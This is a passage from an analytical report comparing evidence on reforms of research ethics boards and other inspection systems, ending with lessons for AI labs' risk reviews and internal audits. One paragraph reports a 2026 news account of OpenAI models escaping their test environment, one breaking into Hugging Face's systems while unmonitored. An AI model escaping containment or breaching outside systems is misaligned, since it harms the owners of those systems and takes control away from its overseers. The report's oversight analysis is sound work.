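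Duplicate review was still common four years after the NIH rule took effect. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) summarises a half-day workshop in March 2022 with people from 47 institutions, agencies and boards. Participants reported that most hospitals relying on an outside board still wanted a separate application. Some needed it to check staffing, equipment or radiation safety, which remain the hospital's responsibility. Others reviewed the study against all the federal criteria again. The lead researcher's team often had to relay messages between the board and dozens of hospitals, without the training or money to do it well.

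The workshop participants wanted exceptions for low-risk studies, since arranging for a single board can take more work than several quick local approvals. They run the system every day, so they know where problems arise, but the workshop didn't measure how often they occur.

The effect of the single-board rule is still disputed. Min-Fu Tsan, an IRB researcher, has argued that it eliminated the delays that multiple boards caused. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, replies that studies since 2018 found that burdens persisted and sometimes increased. He also cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from kickoff call to approval by a central board was 216 days, though that period probably includes weeks when the researchers were still preparing their application. Pearce campaigns against slow ethics review, but Green and colleagues,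 who support the single-board system, describe many of the same problems.

Some also argue that one board would deliberate better than many. When forty boards review one trial, each may assume that another has examined the dangers. Jerry Menikoff, writing in 2010, called this a diffusion of responsibility that might expose patients to undue risk, as *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* recounts. Local board members reply that they know their patients and their researchers' track records, according to the interviews in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*. In support of local review, Green and colleagues point out that a treatment may be standard care at one hospital and unusual at another, which changes the risk of joining a trial, and that a distant board may not know this.

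Both arguments are plausible, and comparing what central and local boards notice in the same study could test them. But when researchers asked to study single boards, most of the commercial boards declined.

### Who speaks at meetings

Reformers have also tried to improve discussion by changing who takes part. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) examined meetings at eight of the 25 American academic medical centers with the most NIH funding. Chairs and the members assigned to present a study contributed substantially, and everyone else said little. Since some boards have 15 or more members and the rules require only five, Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might do the work equally well.

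A board member who says little may still be useful. She may keep quiet because the presenter has already made her point, and the presenter may prepare more carefully because she is listening. A hospital could test this by having a large board and a small one review the same studies.

Outside members are supposed to bring a perspective that scientists lack. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that these members rarely served as the main reviewer and were hesitant to do so. Among members with no assigned role, they played a markedly greater part than the others and concentrated more on what the consent form told patients. They seemed to provide a non-scientist's view of the study more than represent the community. Their focus on consent forms helps patients understand what they are agreeing to, but adds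 to the attention boards already give those forms.

How boards treat these members may affect what they contribute. On NIH boards, 28 non-scientists said they took an active part and others listened to them. But Eder (2023), in *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, reports that studies of academic medical centers found such members felt unprepared and not respected. Eder also describes a board where more people spoke about social and behavioural studies than about medical ones. The researchers who observed it thought members felt more confident of their own expertise on social and behavioural subjects. If so, some of the silence that Candilis and colleagues observed may come from deference to doctors.

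Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* reports that lay members have asked for more training in ethics and research for all board members, including themselves. Training might give lay members the confidence to question a cardiologist. Boards could easily check this by counting how often lay members speak before and after the training, and recording whether the board changes anything as a result.

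### Inviting the researcher

Ethics boards often send written questions to a researcher who could have answered them in a minute. Taylor, Currie and Kass (2008), in *A Study to Evaluate the Effect of Investigator Attendance*, tested whether inviting researchers to board meetings saves time. Johns Hopkins had four boards that received studies more or less at random, only two of which routinely invited the researcher, so the comparison was close to an experiment.

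A comparison of 50 studies from each pair of boards found no significant difference in days to approval, letters exchanged or number of meetings. But one board had switched to inviting researchers during the period. Its average time to approval fell from 114 days to 70, and its average number of meetings per study fell from 2.4 to 1.7.

The random comparison is stronger evidence than the change at one board. That board's records begin in March 2002, eight months after federal regulators suspended research at Johns Hopkins, so the board may have been getting faster as the university recovered. Taylor, Currie and Kass knew of no other substantial change at the board but could not rule one out. But the random comparison had only two boards on each side, so an unusually efficient chair on one of the boards without researchers could have hidden a real benefit.

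They measured only the efficiency of review, although they hoped attendance would also improve its quality. They included only studies that a board had approved, so if a face-to-face conversation had led a board to reject a dangerous trial, that trial would not have been in the data.

A later reform called Real-Time IRB goes further by having researchers revise their plans during the meeting. Pearce reports that it cut the average review time from 63 days to 18.8. Revising on the spot could also help deliberation, since members can see whether a change answers their concern, but it could pressure them to accept a quick fix while the researcher waits.

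### Several committees, one application

The Health Research Authority runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debate, in which several committees review the same application and then compare their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises and an earlier one in which the committees had not known they were being compared. It calculated what share of the themes each committee raised were among the most common across all the committees. The averages for the three exercises were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32, so most of the themes a committee raised were not among the common ones.

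Unlike most research on reform, this research examines what committees discussed. But a low score isn't necessarily bad, because a committee that spots a danger everyone else has missed would score lower for mentioning it. The sociologist Laura Stark, who observed three American boards, told the federal webinar that boards often follow their own precedents. Two boards can therefore disagree even though each treats similar studies alike.

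In *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, Klitzman suggests common guidelines for interpreting the regulations, which would probably make boards more consistent. The British exercises may be better for deliberation, because members see what another committee thought of and can ask why they missed it. Trace and Kolstoe showed that the exercises reveal differences between committees, but did not test whether committees review later applications better as a result.

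### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review begins earlier than most ethics boards, which usually see a study after the researchers have designed it and secured funding. Researchers who win a grant from a participating programme can't receive the money until they submit a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several fields reads the statement and may send it back with questions. The process covers harms that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review, such as a medical AI system that works worse for some groups of patients.

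*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the first year of the review process of the same name, when it covered a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the true share who felt that influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

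This evaluation comes closer than the others to testing whether a review changed anything of substance. But the researchers were judging the influence on their own work, and they might want another grant from the same university. The evaluators had designed the process themselves and had no comparison group of projects funded without it. "Influenced the design" could also mean anything from a new dataset to one extra paragraph. Comparing the first proposals with what the researchers eventually did would be more convincing.

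Three of the people behind the Stanford process later joined a debate in the *American Journal of Bioethics* about whether IRBs should consider harms to groups. For example, a genetic study might lead employers to discriminate against an ethnic group, including members who never took part. Chapman and colleagues had recommended large changes to IRBs so that they could consider such harms.

Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, share the concern but oppose the solution. They argue that IRBs are already overburdened and not equipped to predict such effects. Informed consent can't solve the problem either, because a person who refuses to join a study is still exposed if others from the group agree. They also fear that researchers who leave ethics to a board will stop thinking about it themselves.

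Those are good reasons not to rely on IRBs alone, but voluntary reflection has limits too. A researcher whose career depends on a project may not see its worst risk, or may not want to give the project up. Stanford's process is effective partly because it withholds funding. The European Research Council goes further for projects with complex ethical issues and writes researchers' promises into the grant contract. Waeiss and colleagues admit that the Stanford model takes a lot of faculty time and could turn into an "ethics checklist" if it had to handle thousands of proposals.

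### Fast reviews of COVID-19 research

In early 2020, ethics boards had to review many urgent studies while their staff worked from home. Taylor, Serpico and colleagues asked 32 institutions how they coped, and 11 of them supplied figures on 822 COVID-19 studies from March to May.

| Type of review | COVID-19 studies, average days | Earlier survey of other institutions, average days |
|---|---|---|
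| Full board | 15.8 | 40.3 |
| Expedited | 15.4 | 20.1 |
| Exempt | 10.8 | 11.7 |

Boards saved by far the most time, on average, on the studies that needed the most scrutiny, which went to a full board. But that average comes from only about 40 studies, 5% of the total. Of the 14 institutions that described their methods, nine prioritized COVID-19 studies over all others and six held extra meetings. Most other in-person research had stopped. A board can't prioritize every study, so it probably couldn't keep up this pace in a normal year.

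It is harder to tell whether the boards were careful, but at least some reviewers were still reading the files and raising objections. Six institutions shared documents on 194 studies. For 150, the documents were straightforward approval letters. For nearly all of the other 44, they mentioned routine problems such as missing training records, and for 15 of the 44 they raised at least one general ethical concern, such as risk, privacy or study design.

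Those 15 are about 8% of the 194 studies. The share may be low because most COVID-19 studies were surveys and other low-risk work, or because reviewers were in a hurry. Taylor and colleagues had no letters from before the pandemic for comparison and draw no conclusions about quality. Letters also leave out most of what members say to each other. The institutions had volunteered and were probably better prepared than most. The pandemic showed that boards can be much faster when an institution makes speed a priority, but not whether they can do so without missing anything.

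### Defining an effective board

The COVID-19 study came from the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO). Researchers and heads of ethics offices founded AEREO in 2018 to find out whether ethics boards work. AEREO names four outcomes that matter: protecting participants, promoting valuable research, encouraging concern for ethics within an institution, and earning public trust. At the federal webinar in October 2024, its co-chair Holly Taylor said that the field still could not judge whether a board was effective or compare one board with another.

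The regulators held the webinar because the Government Accountability Office had told them to examine ways of measuring review boards' effectiveness. Speakers discussed accrediting the boards, assessing their deliberations, checking whether researchers follow the approved plan, and asking research participants about their experience.

Accreditation is the reform with the most data, but the data are opinions. In a 2021 survey of administrators at accredited organisations, 73% thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants and 72% thought it had improved the quality of review. Only 41% of those contacted replied, and people who have spent months earning accreditation have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. In a newer programme run by the University of California and Stanford, staff from other universities watch a board's meetings. These observers can see whether members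 weigh the risks, although members may behave better when they are being watched.

Like Rosenfeld, Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the commercial company Advarra, warned against judging boards by harm to participants. He would ask whether a board was justified in approving a study, given the information it had. For the blood-pressure trial, outside cardiologists could read the original file without knowing the outcome and decide whether two weeks was defensible. This would take more work than counting days, and the cardiologists might disagree, but it would test the board's judgement.

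Even without a perfect measure, reformers could repeat the counts that Lidz and colleagues made at board meetings, once before a reform and once after it. That would at least show whether boards had started talking about risks and benefits more often.

### Letting researchers choose their board

IFP wants to give federally funded researchers the right to choose any board that meets federal requirements, even if their university disagrees. Researchers would pay for the review directly from their grants, so that they could see what it costs. IFP expects boards to improve if they have to compete for researchers.

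Its evidence covers only speed and fees. For industry-sponsored studies, it found that 44 research universities and three commercial boards charged similar fees, except that the commercial boards charged more for continuing review. The speed comparison used 2009 to 2011 records from one Veterans Affairs medical center and figures published by a commercial board. The center and the board may have reviewed quite different studies.

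Researchers who can choose their board may choose the most lenient one. IFP answers that every board must follow the same rules and that a failed federal audit could put a board out of business. Coast IRB closed after the GAO's undercover test, but it had already been approving studies for years. IFP also proposes accreditation and more federal spot checks. These would help most if inspectors tested how boards handle a bad study, as the GAO did, instead of only reading their files.

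### Ranking the evidence

The table puts first the reforms whose effects researchers have managed to separate best from other causes, even where they found no effect.

| Reform | Best comparison | Result | Evidence on deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers attend meetings | Near-random assignment to four boards | No difference in speed; one board got faster after changing its policy | None |
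| 2. Central or single boards | Hospitals with and without the National Cancer Institute's board | About 34 days faster; mixed results elsewhere | None |
| 3. Emergency handling of COVID-19 studies | Earlier survey of other institutions | Full-board review took less than half as long | Some letters, with no earlier ones to compare |
| 4. Stanford's review before funding | None | 58% said it influenced their project's design | Researchers' own reports |
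| 5. Shared review exercises | Several committees given one application | Committees raised many different points | Minutes, but no test of later reviews |
| 6. Outside members and training | Observation and interviews | Outside members focus on consent and often feel unprepared | Who spoke and about what, but not the effect on decisions |
| 7. Wider exemptions and proportionate review | Average times for different kinds of study | Lighter review is quicker | None |
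| 8. Free choice of board | None | Untested | None |

If the table ranked reforms only by evidence that they improved deliberation, Stanford's review would come first, because most of the researchers reported that it had influenced their plans. That evidence is weak, since it comes from a small survey by the people who ran the process. Shared review exercises would come next because they at least compare what committees noticed. The two reforms now at the top would fall to the bottom, with the others that have no evidence on deliberation, although they may have improved it without anyone checking.

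## Reforms tested in other inspection systems

Inspection in some other fields is easier to check than an ethics board's work. A second engineer can measure what comes out of a factory, and a hospital can count deaths after surgery. Researchers in these fields have been able to test whether a reform made inspection more than a formality.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

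Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
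- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

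Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The reform cut the rate of false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so the reform changed how firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

The plants in the reform also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants, but in the original paper the fall was clear only for water. The average reduction also depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard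 deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed. The penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

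The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant under the reform got all of its parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but didn't fear a repeat visit could keep the extra money and still sell the plant a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat visits.

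The evidence on the separate parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began and stayed flat at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump. Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate after an engineer rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that repeat visits have an effect of their own.

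Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said the new guidelines also required double-checks of auditors' work. However, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". No one has tested the reform without repeat measurements, so we can't assume that the statewide version cuts false readings by close to 80%.

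India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment of auditors into national rules on environmental audits. It left auditors' fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's tasks also include audits assigned by a project's owner, so it is unclear how much of their power to choose auditors owners will lose.

### Surgical checklists with and without training

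*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Before the first cut, for example, members of the surgical team introduce themselves, confirm the patient and the operation, and say what might go wrong. After the hospitals adopted the list, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%.

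Teams still often skipped steps. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, describes a debate about whether the list itself saved lives or whether the change in operating theatre culture that came with it did. The study also had no comparison hospitals, and the teams knew that researchers were watching them, which alone may have made them more careful.

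Ontario's government then told every hospital to use a checklist and, from July 2010, to report how often it did. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

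Checklist drift is one possible explanation. A nurse can tick "team has discussed risks" while the surgeon is still washing his hands. In an editorial on the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that hospitals were using the list as fully as they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. But Urbach and colleagues worked from hospital surveys and records, which can't show what people said in the operating theatre.

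The result also has simpler explanations. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate with it, so Ontario's rate had less room to fall. Three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits. The improvement at the eight hospitals may also have had causes other than the checklist, in which case there was no large effect for Ontario to reproduce.

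If drift were the problem, we would expect checklists to work better in hospitals that also trained staff to talk to one another. The US Veterans Health Administration gave surgical teams such training, including briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received it with 34 that had not. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina that focused on how surgical teams behave. Fourteen hospitals completed it.

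| Where | What hospitals introduced | Deaths before and after | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities, 2007–2008 | Checklist, with researchers present | 1.5% to 0.8% | None |
| Ontario, around 2010 | Checklist, with reporting of its use | 0.71% to 0.65% | None |
| US Veterans hospitals | Team training with checklists | 1.7% to 1.4% | 1.5% to 1.4% |
| South Carolina, 2010–2013 | Twelve-part programme | 3.38% to 2.84% | 3.50% to 3.71% |

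Readers can compare changes within a row, but not death rates between rows, because the studies counted different operations.

Deaths fell by 18% at the Veterans hospitals that received training, compared with 7% at the others. Some later accounts overstate this result. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, reports that deaths fell by almost 50% with training. That figure comes from a matched comparison, in which the decline was about 50% larger at the trained hospitals than at the others. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate and ended at the same rate as the rest, so some of the extra improvement might have happened anyway. However, deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, as we would expect if training helped.

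South Carolina's comparison is more striking, because deaths fell at the hospitals that completed twelve steps and not at the others. But the hospitals volunteered, and many that joined did not finish. Those that finished probably had managers who cared about safety and were improving other things too.

Scotland introduced the WHO surgical checklist as part of a national safety programme. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 37% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Deaths had barely been falling before the programme, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. A general improvement in Scottish hospitals is therefore a less likely cause, but these comparisons can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

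Other studies of training had mixed results. In the review of dedicated teams, the only trial that assigned hospitals at random found no significant difference in deaths. Its margin of error was so wide that training could have saved many lives or none, and the reviewers thought the trial had serious flaws. In another study, deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of training but had risen to 1.5% a year later. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American programme of training, monitoring and coaching in which infections after bowel surgery halved but deaths did not fall.

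Together, the studies give some support to the idea that a checklist works by getting people to talk, and that ordering staff to use one may not achieve this. A more convincing test would randomly assign hospitals to use the checklist alone or with training, and have observers in the operating theatre record whether anyone raised a concern and whether the surgeon responded.

### Thirty-one standards or five hundred

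In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards. One required a "homelike environment" and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most checked over a thousand once state rules were included. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the two systems in *The Politics of Legalism*. At first they were embarrassed by the Australian standards, which they thought were too vague for two inspectors to apply in the same way.

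They tested this at 50 homes in two Australian states. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team, without either side discussing the standards with the other. Both then rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The nurse and the team gave the same rating for the homelike environment at 88% of homes, and at 94% after comparing notes. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

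American studies had found much less agreement. At 20 homes in Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors cited 437 deficiencies between them, but only 8% appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes the day after the official team did. It repeated a quarter of the official team's citations and found twice as many problems overall.

These figures exaggerate the difference because the Australian percentage includes cases where both inspectors were satisfied, while the American one counts only the problems that at least one team cited. Suppose the Wisconsin inspectors had about 500 standards to rate at each of 20 homes. They would have made about 10,000 pairs of ratings and disagreed on about 400, which is 96% agreement by the Australian measure.

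That 96% would be almost no evidence of consistency, since almost every rating was a pass. The Australian agreement is stronger evidence, because fewer than half the homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards, and the inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes. The timing of visits also affects agreement. When two American teams inspected 13 homes at the same time, both teams cited the same 58% of the deficiencies. So the Australian inspectors were probably more consistent, but by less than a comparison of 88% with 8% would suggest.

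Braithwaite and Braithwaite base their explanation on watching 103 inspections in the two countries. No American inspector could keep so many rules in mind. A team would find something wrong, look for a rule to cite it under, and tick "met" for everything else without discussion. One team thought a home's food was so bad that a dietician needed to assess it properly. To meet its deadline, the team passed the home on every dietary standard and came back two weeks later. More rules gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose how many to cite for a single problem and how serious to make it look.

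Nursing homes also learned from precise rules what to prepare for inspections. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in people who were asleep. Australian inspectors instead had to discuss each of the 31 standards, list the good and bad points they had found, and explain their ratings to the home's managers. They asked residents whether they liked the food, because two inspectors can agree on whether residents like it even if their own tastes differ.

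Agreement doesn't prove that inspectors are right, as Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge. Two Australian inspectors could both ask about residents' money, hear a reassuring answer and miss a fraud that an audit would have exposed. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and sometimes found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the standard Australian visit consistently missed. The Australian study also had only one independent nurse at each home, and it tested agreement within states but not between them. The quality of the inspectors' training and discussions may have mattered as much as the number of standards. About 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on what the standards meant.

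Australia replaced this system with accreditation in the late 1990s. The Braithwaites returned to the subject with Toni Makkai in *Regulating Aged Care*, a 2007 book with "ritualism" in its subtitle. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that inspectors had found 45 of Bupa's 72 Australian homes failing health and safety standards, and blames the design of regulation. These failures came about three decades after the 1987 reform and under different arrangements, so they are poor evidence against the 31 standards. But they suggest that a country can lose a good inspection system, and that finding failures is not enough to correct them.

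Few other studies have compared the two approaches. According to a UK government paper on regulation by goals and by rules, systematic evidence is limited and regulators nearly always mix the two. For instance, a broad standard can come with guidance on how to meet it, and a strict rule can have exceptions. The nursing home comparison is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't establish that broad standards are better in general.

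### A safety case that missed the danger

A safety case should be hard to reduce to box-ticking because it is an argument, not a list. Britain's Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air duct.

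The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the accident. His Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The aerospace company BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the ministry and finished it only in 2005. The duct and the fuel pipes near it were in plain view.

According to the Review, BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's own team did not check closely. QinetiQ, the firm acting as independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable, meaning one or two in the life of the fleet, but the military inquiry into the crash counted about 40 a year.

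Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for so long. People who believe that will treat a safety case as a way of writing down what they already know. The Nimrod safety case was ritual in the sense used for ethics boards, since the people who wrote it did not expect any finding to change the decision to keep flying. It could also be described as capture, because BAE was assessing an aircraft it supported commercially, and as defensive documentation, because the ministry wanted a document that its rules required.

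The Review found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. They were too long and obscure. The ministry often left them to outside contractors, who had little contact with the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process but did not check whether the argument was right.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He said the organisation operating the equipment should write them itself, with help from crews and engineers, and keep them up to date. He also called for a stronger, more independent regulator, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

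These proposals are sensible responses to what went wrong, but no one appears to have shown that they work. The Nimrod model that crashed left service in March 2010, so nobody could compare its old safety case with a better one. Accident figures can't show whether the proposals work either, because fatal accidents are too rare and Britain's aircraft and wars have changed too much since then.

The Review also began with a crash and worked backwards. Investigators who do this will nearly always find bad paperwork, and they don't see the long, outsourced safety cases that did catch a fault. Researchers could test the remedies more fairly by giving several teams of engineers the same design with known faults in it and counting the faults each team finds. Some teams would write a short safety case with the operators' help, and the others would write a conventional one.

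### What the four cases support together

The Gujarat experiment is by far the strongest evidence that a reform can turn an empty inspection into a real one. The evidence on team training in surgery is promising but mixed. The nursing-home study is careful, but the two countries it compares differed in many ways. The Nimrod Review diagnoses the problem and proposes some remedies, which are untested.

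The reforms with the best results required someone to examine directly the conditions that the records described. Engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again. Australian inspectors asked residents about their lives and then had to defend their ratings to colleagues. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, neither the ministry nor its adviser compared the paperwork closely enough with the aircraft, although records of the fuel leaks existed.

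Governments tend to leave out this kind of checking when they expand a reform. Gujarat kept random assignment, which its software could handle, but did not send engineers back to the plants. Ontario required hospitals to use a checklist and report on it, which may have been easier than changing how surgeons and nurses talk to each other. Officials can write such requirements into a rule and confirm from a desk that everyone has met them. If these requirements are also the easiest to meet without thinking, a reform that worked in a trial may do much less once it is expanded.

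A precise measure is safer when it is close to what people care about and someone independent repeats the measurement without warning. Gujarat's reform relied on exact measurements of pollution itself, which the regulator wanted to reduce. But the Braithwaites found that exact rules made American nursing home inspections worse. Attendance at a home's activities, for example, is only a rough sign that residents enjoy them, and staff can raise it without making anyone happier.

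None of these studies shows how to improve a judgement that nobody can check soon afterwards. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within two weeks, but an ethics board has no instrument to measure whether two weeks without a blood-pressure drug is an acceptable risk. The closest equivalent to a repeat reading would be to have a second board review a random sample of studies without seeing the first board's decision, and make both boards explain any difference. That would show whether people outside a board find the reasons in its minutes convincing, though both boards could still make the same mistake.

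## Applying the evidence to a lab's risk review

Applying lessons from ethics boards to AI companies assumes that labs and boards do similar work under similar pressures, so their reviews will fail in similar ways and similar remedies will help. There seems to be no published trial of these remedies inside an AI company, so much of the case for them depends on how similar labs and boards are.

### How alike the work is

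An ethics board and a lab's safety group both decide in advance whether a project's benefits justify its risks. Both rely heavily on documents from people who want the project to go ahead. Some of their questions are easy to check, but the most important one is hard. These conditions are almost enough to cause checklist drift, so we should expect it in both places.

However, boards review many studies, most of them low-risk. A board that has read forty blood-pressure trials knows roughly what goes wrong in them. If it misjudges the next one, the trial's safety monitors may notice that patients are having strokes. A lab makes only a few major release decisions a year, and each may concern a model that can do things no earlier model could, so the lab has few precedents. It also gets little feedback, because catastrophes are rare.

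AI labs have one big advantage over ethics boards, which can't run a trial to find out whether the trial is safe. A lab can experiment on its model before release by repeating a surprising test, giving the model more attempts or paying experts to misuse it. Repeat measurements were part of the reform that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly, and they may suit AI labs better than ethics boards.

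### Opposite pressures, similar habits

Board members judge other people's studies and gain little when one goes ahead. If a study goes wrong, or its paperwork has a gap, their university may lose federal money. This helps explain why researchers so often accuse boards of being too cautious. At an AI company, the people who make the final decision judge their own product, and any delay gives rivals time to catch up.

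The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives an example of that pressure. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, though we can't know whether acting on the warning would have prevented the breach.

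These pressures push in opposite directions, but under either one staff can learn to avoid whatever their superiors punish. At a university that is a missing record, and at a lab it may be a late launch. Neither pressure gives people much reason to ask awkward questions about the danger itself. Labs can resist the pressure, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 at some disadvantage to themselves.

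Labs also face less legal compulsion, so they have less reason than universities to pile up defensive records.

The table shows which lessons seem to survive these differences and which may reverse.

| Lesson from ethics boards | At an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Make reviewers answer the hard question and give reasons | Survives: labs also tend to publish conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them |
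| Check directly what the documents describe | Survives, and is easier, because a lab can test the model again |
| Limit reviewers' ties to those they review | Survives, and matters more, because the company is reviewing its own product |
| Use expert staff to help busy volunteers | Matters less: labs already have paid experts, who may all share one outlook |
| Send simple cases down a quick route | May reverse: a board saves time for hard cases, but a lab may wave through a dangerous model |
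| Replace many reviews with one | May reverse: duplication wastes time on a survey, but it could be worth the cost for a very capable model |
| Invite the researcher to the meeting | May reverse: a lab's reviewers already work beside the developers and may need time without them |

The reversals are guesses too. A lab that releases dozens of minor updates does need a quick way to review them, and reviewers who never talk to the developers will misunderstand the model. More importantly, hardly anyone has shown that reforming ethics boards improved their deliberation. The analogy therefore gives labs more reason to expect their risk reviews to fail than to trust these reforms to fix them.

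### Auditing the people who assess the model

Suppose a lab's framework requires a filter for any model with strong hacking skills, and the safety team reports that its filter works. Somebody outside the team should check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an internal audit team could do this. The team consists mainly of employees but reports directly to the board of directors. It tests whether the company's controls work and later checks whether managers have fixed the problems it found. Banks and listed companies routinely have such teams.

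Internal audit mainly addresses the problem of findings that have no consequences, because auditors can take a bad result to the board even if executives would rather launch. It can also examine parts of a company that model tests don't cover. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing the model, the systems around it (such as access controls), and governance, including who may approve or block a release.

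An audit of governance alone takes little effort but can miss serious problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, and an auditor who read only the procedures might have been satisfied. But Equifax had also left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

Internal auditors are also open to capture. The company pays them, and those with the right skills will often come from its safety team, so they may judge controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period in such cases. They favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists and, where necessary, withhold the most sensitive information from them.

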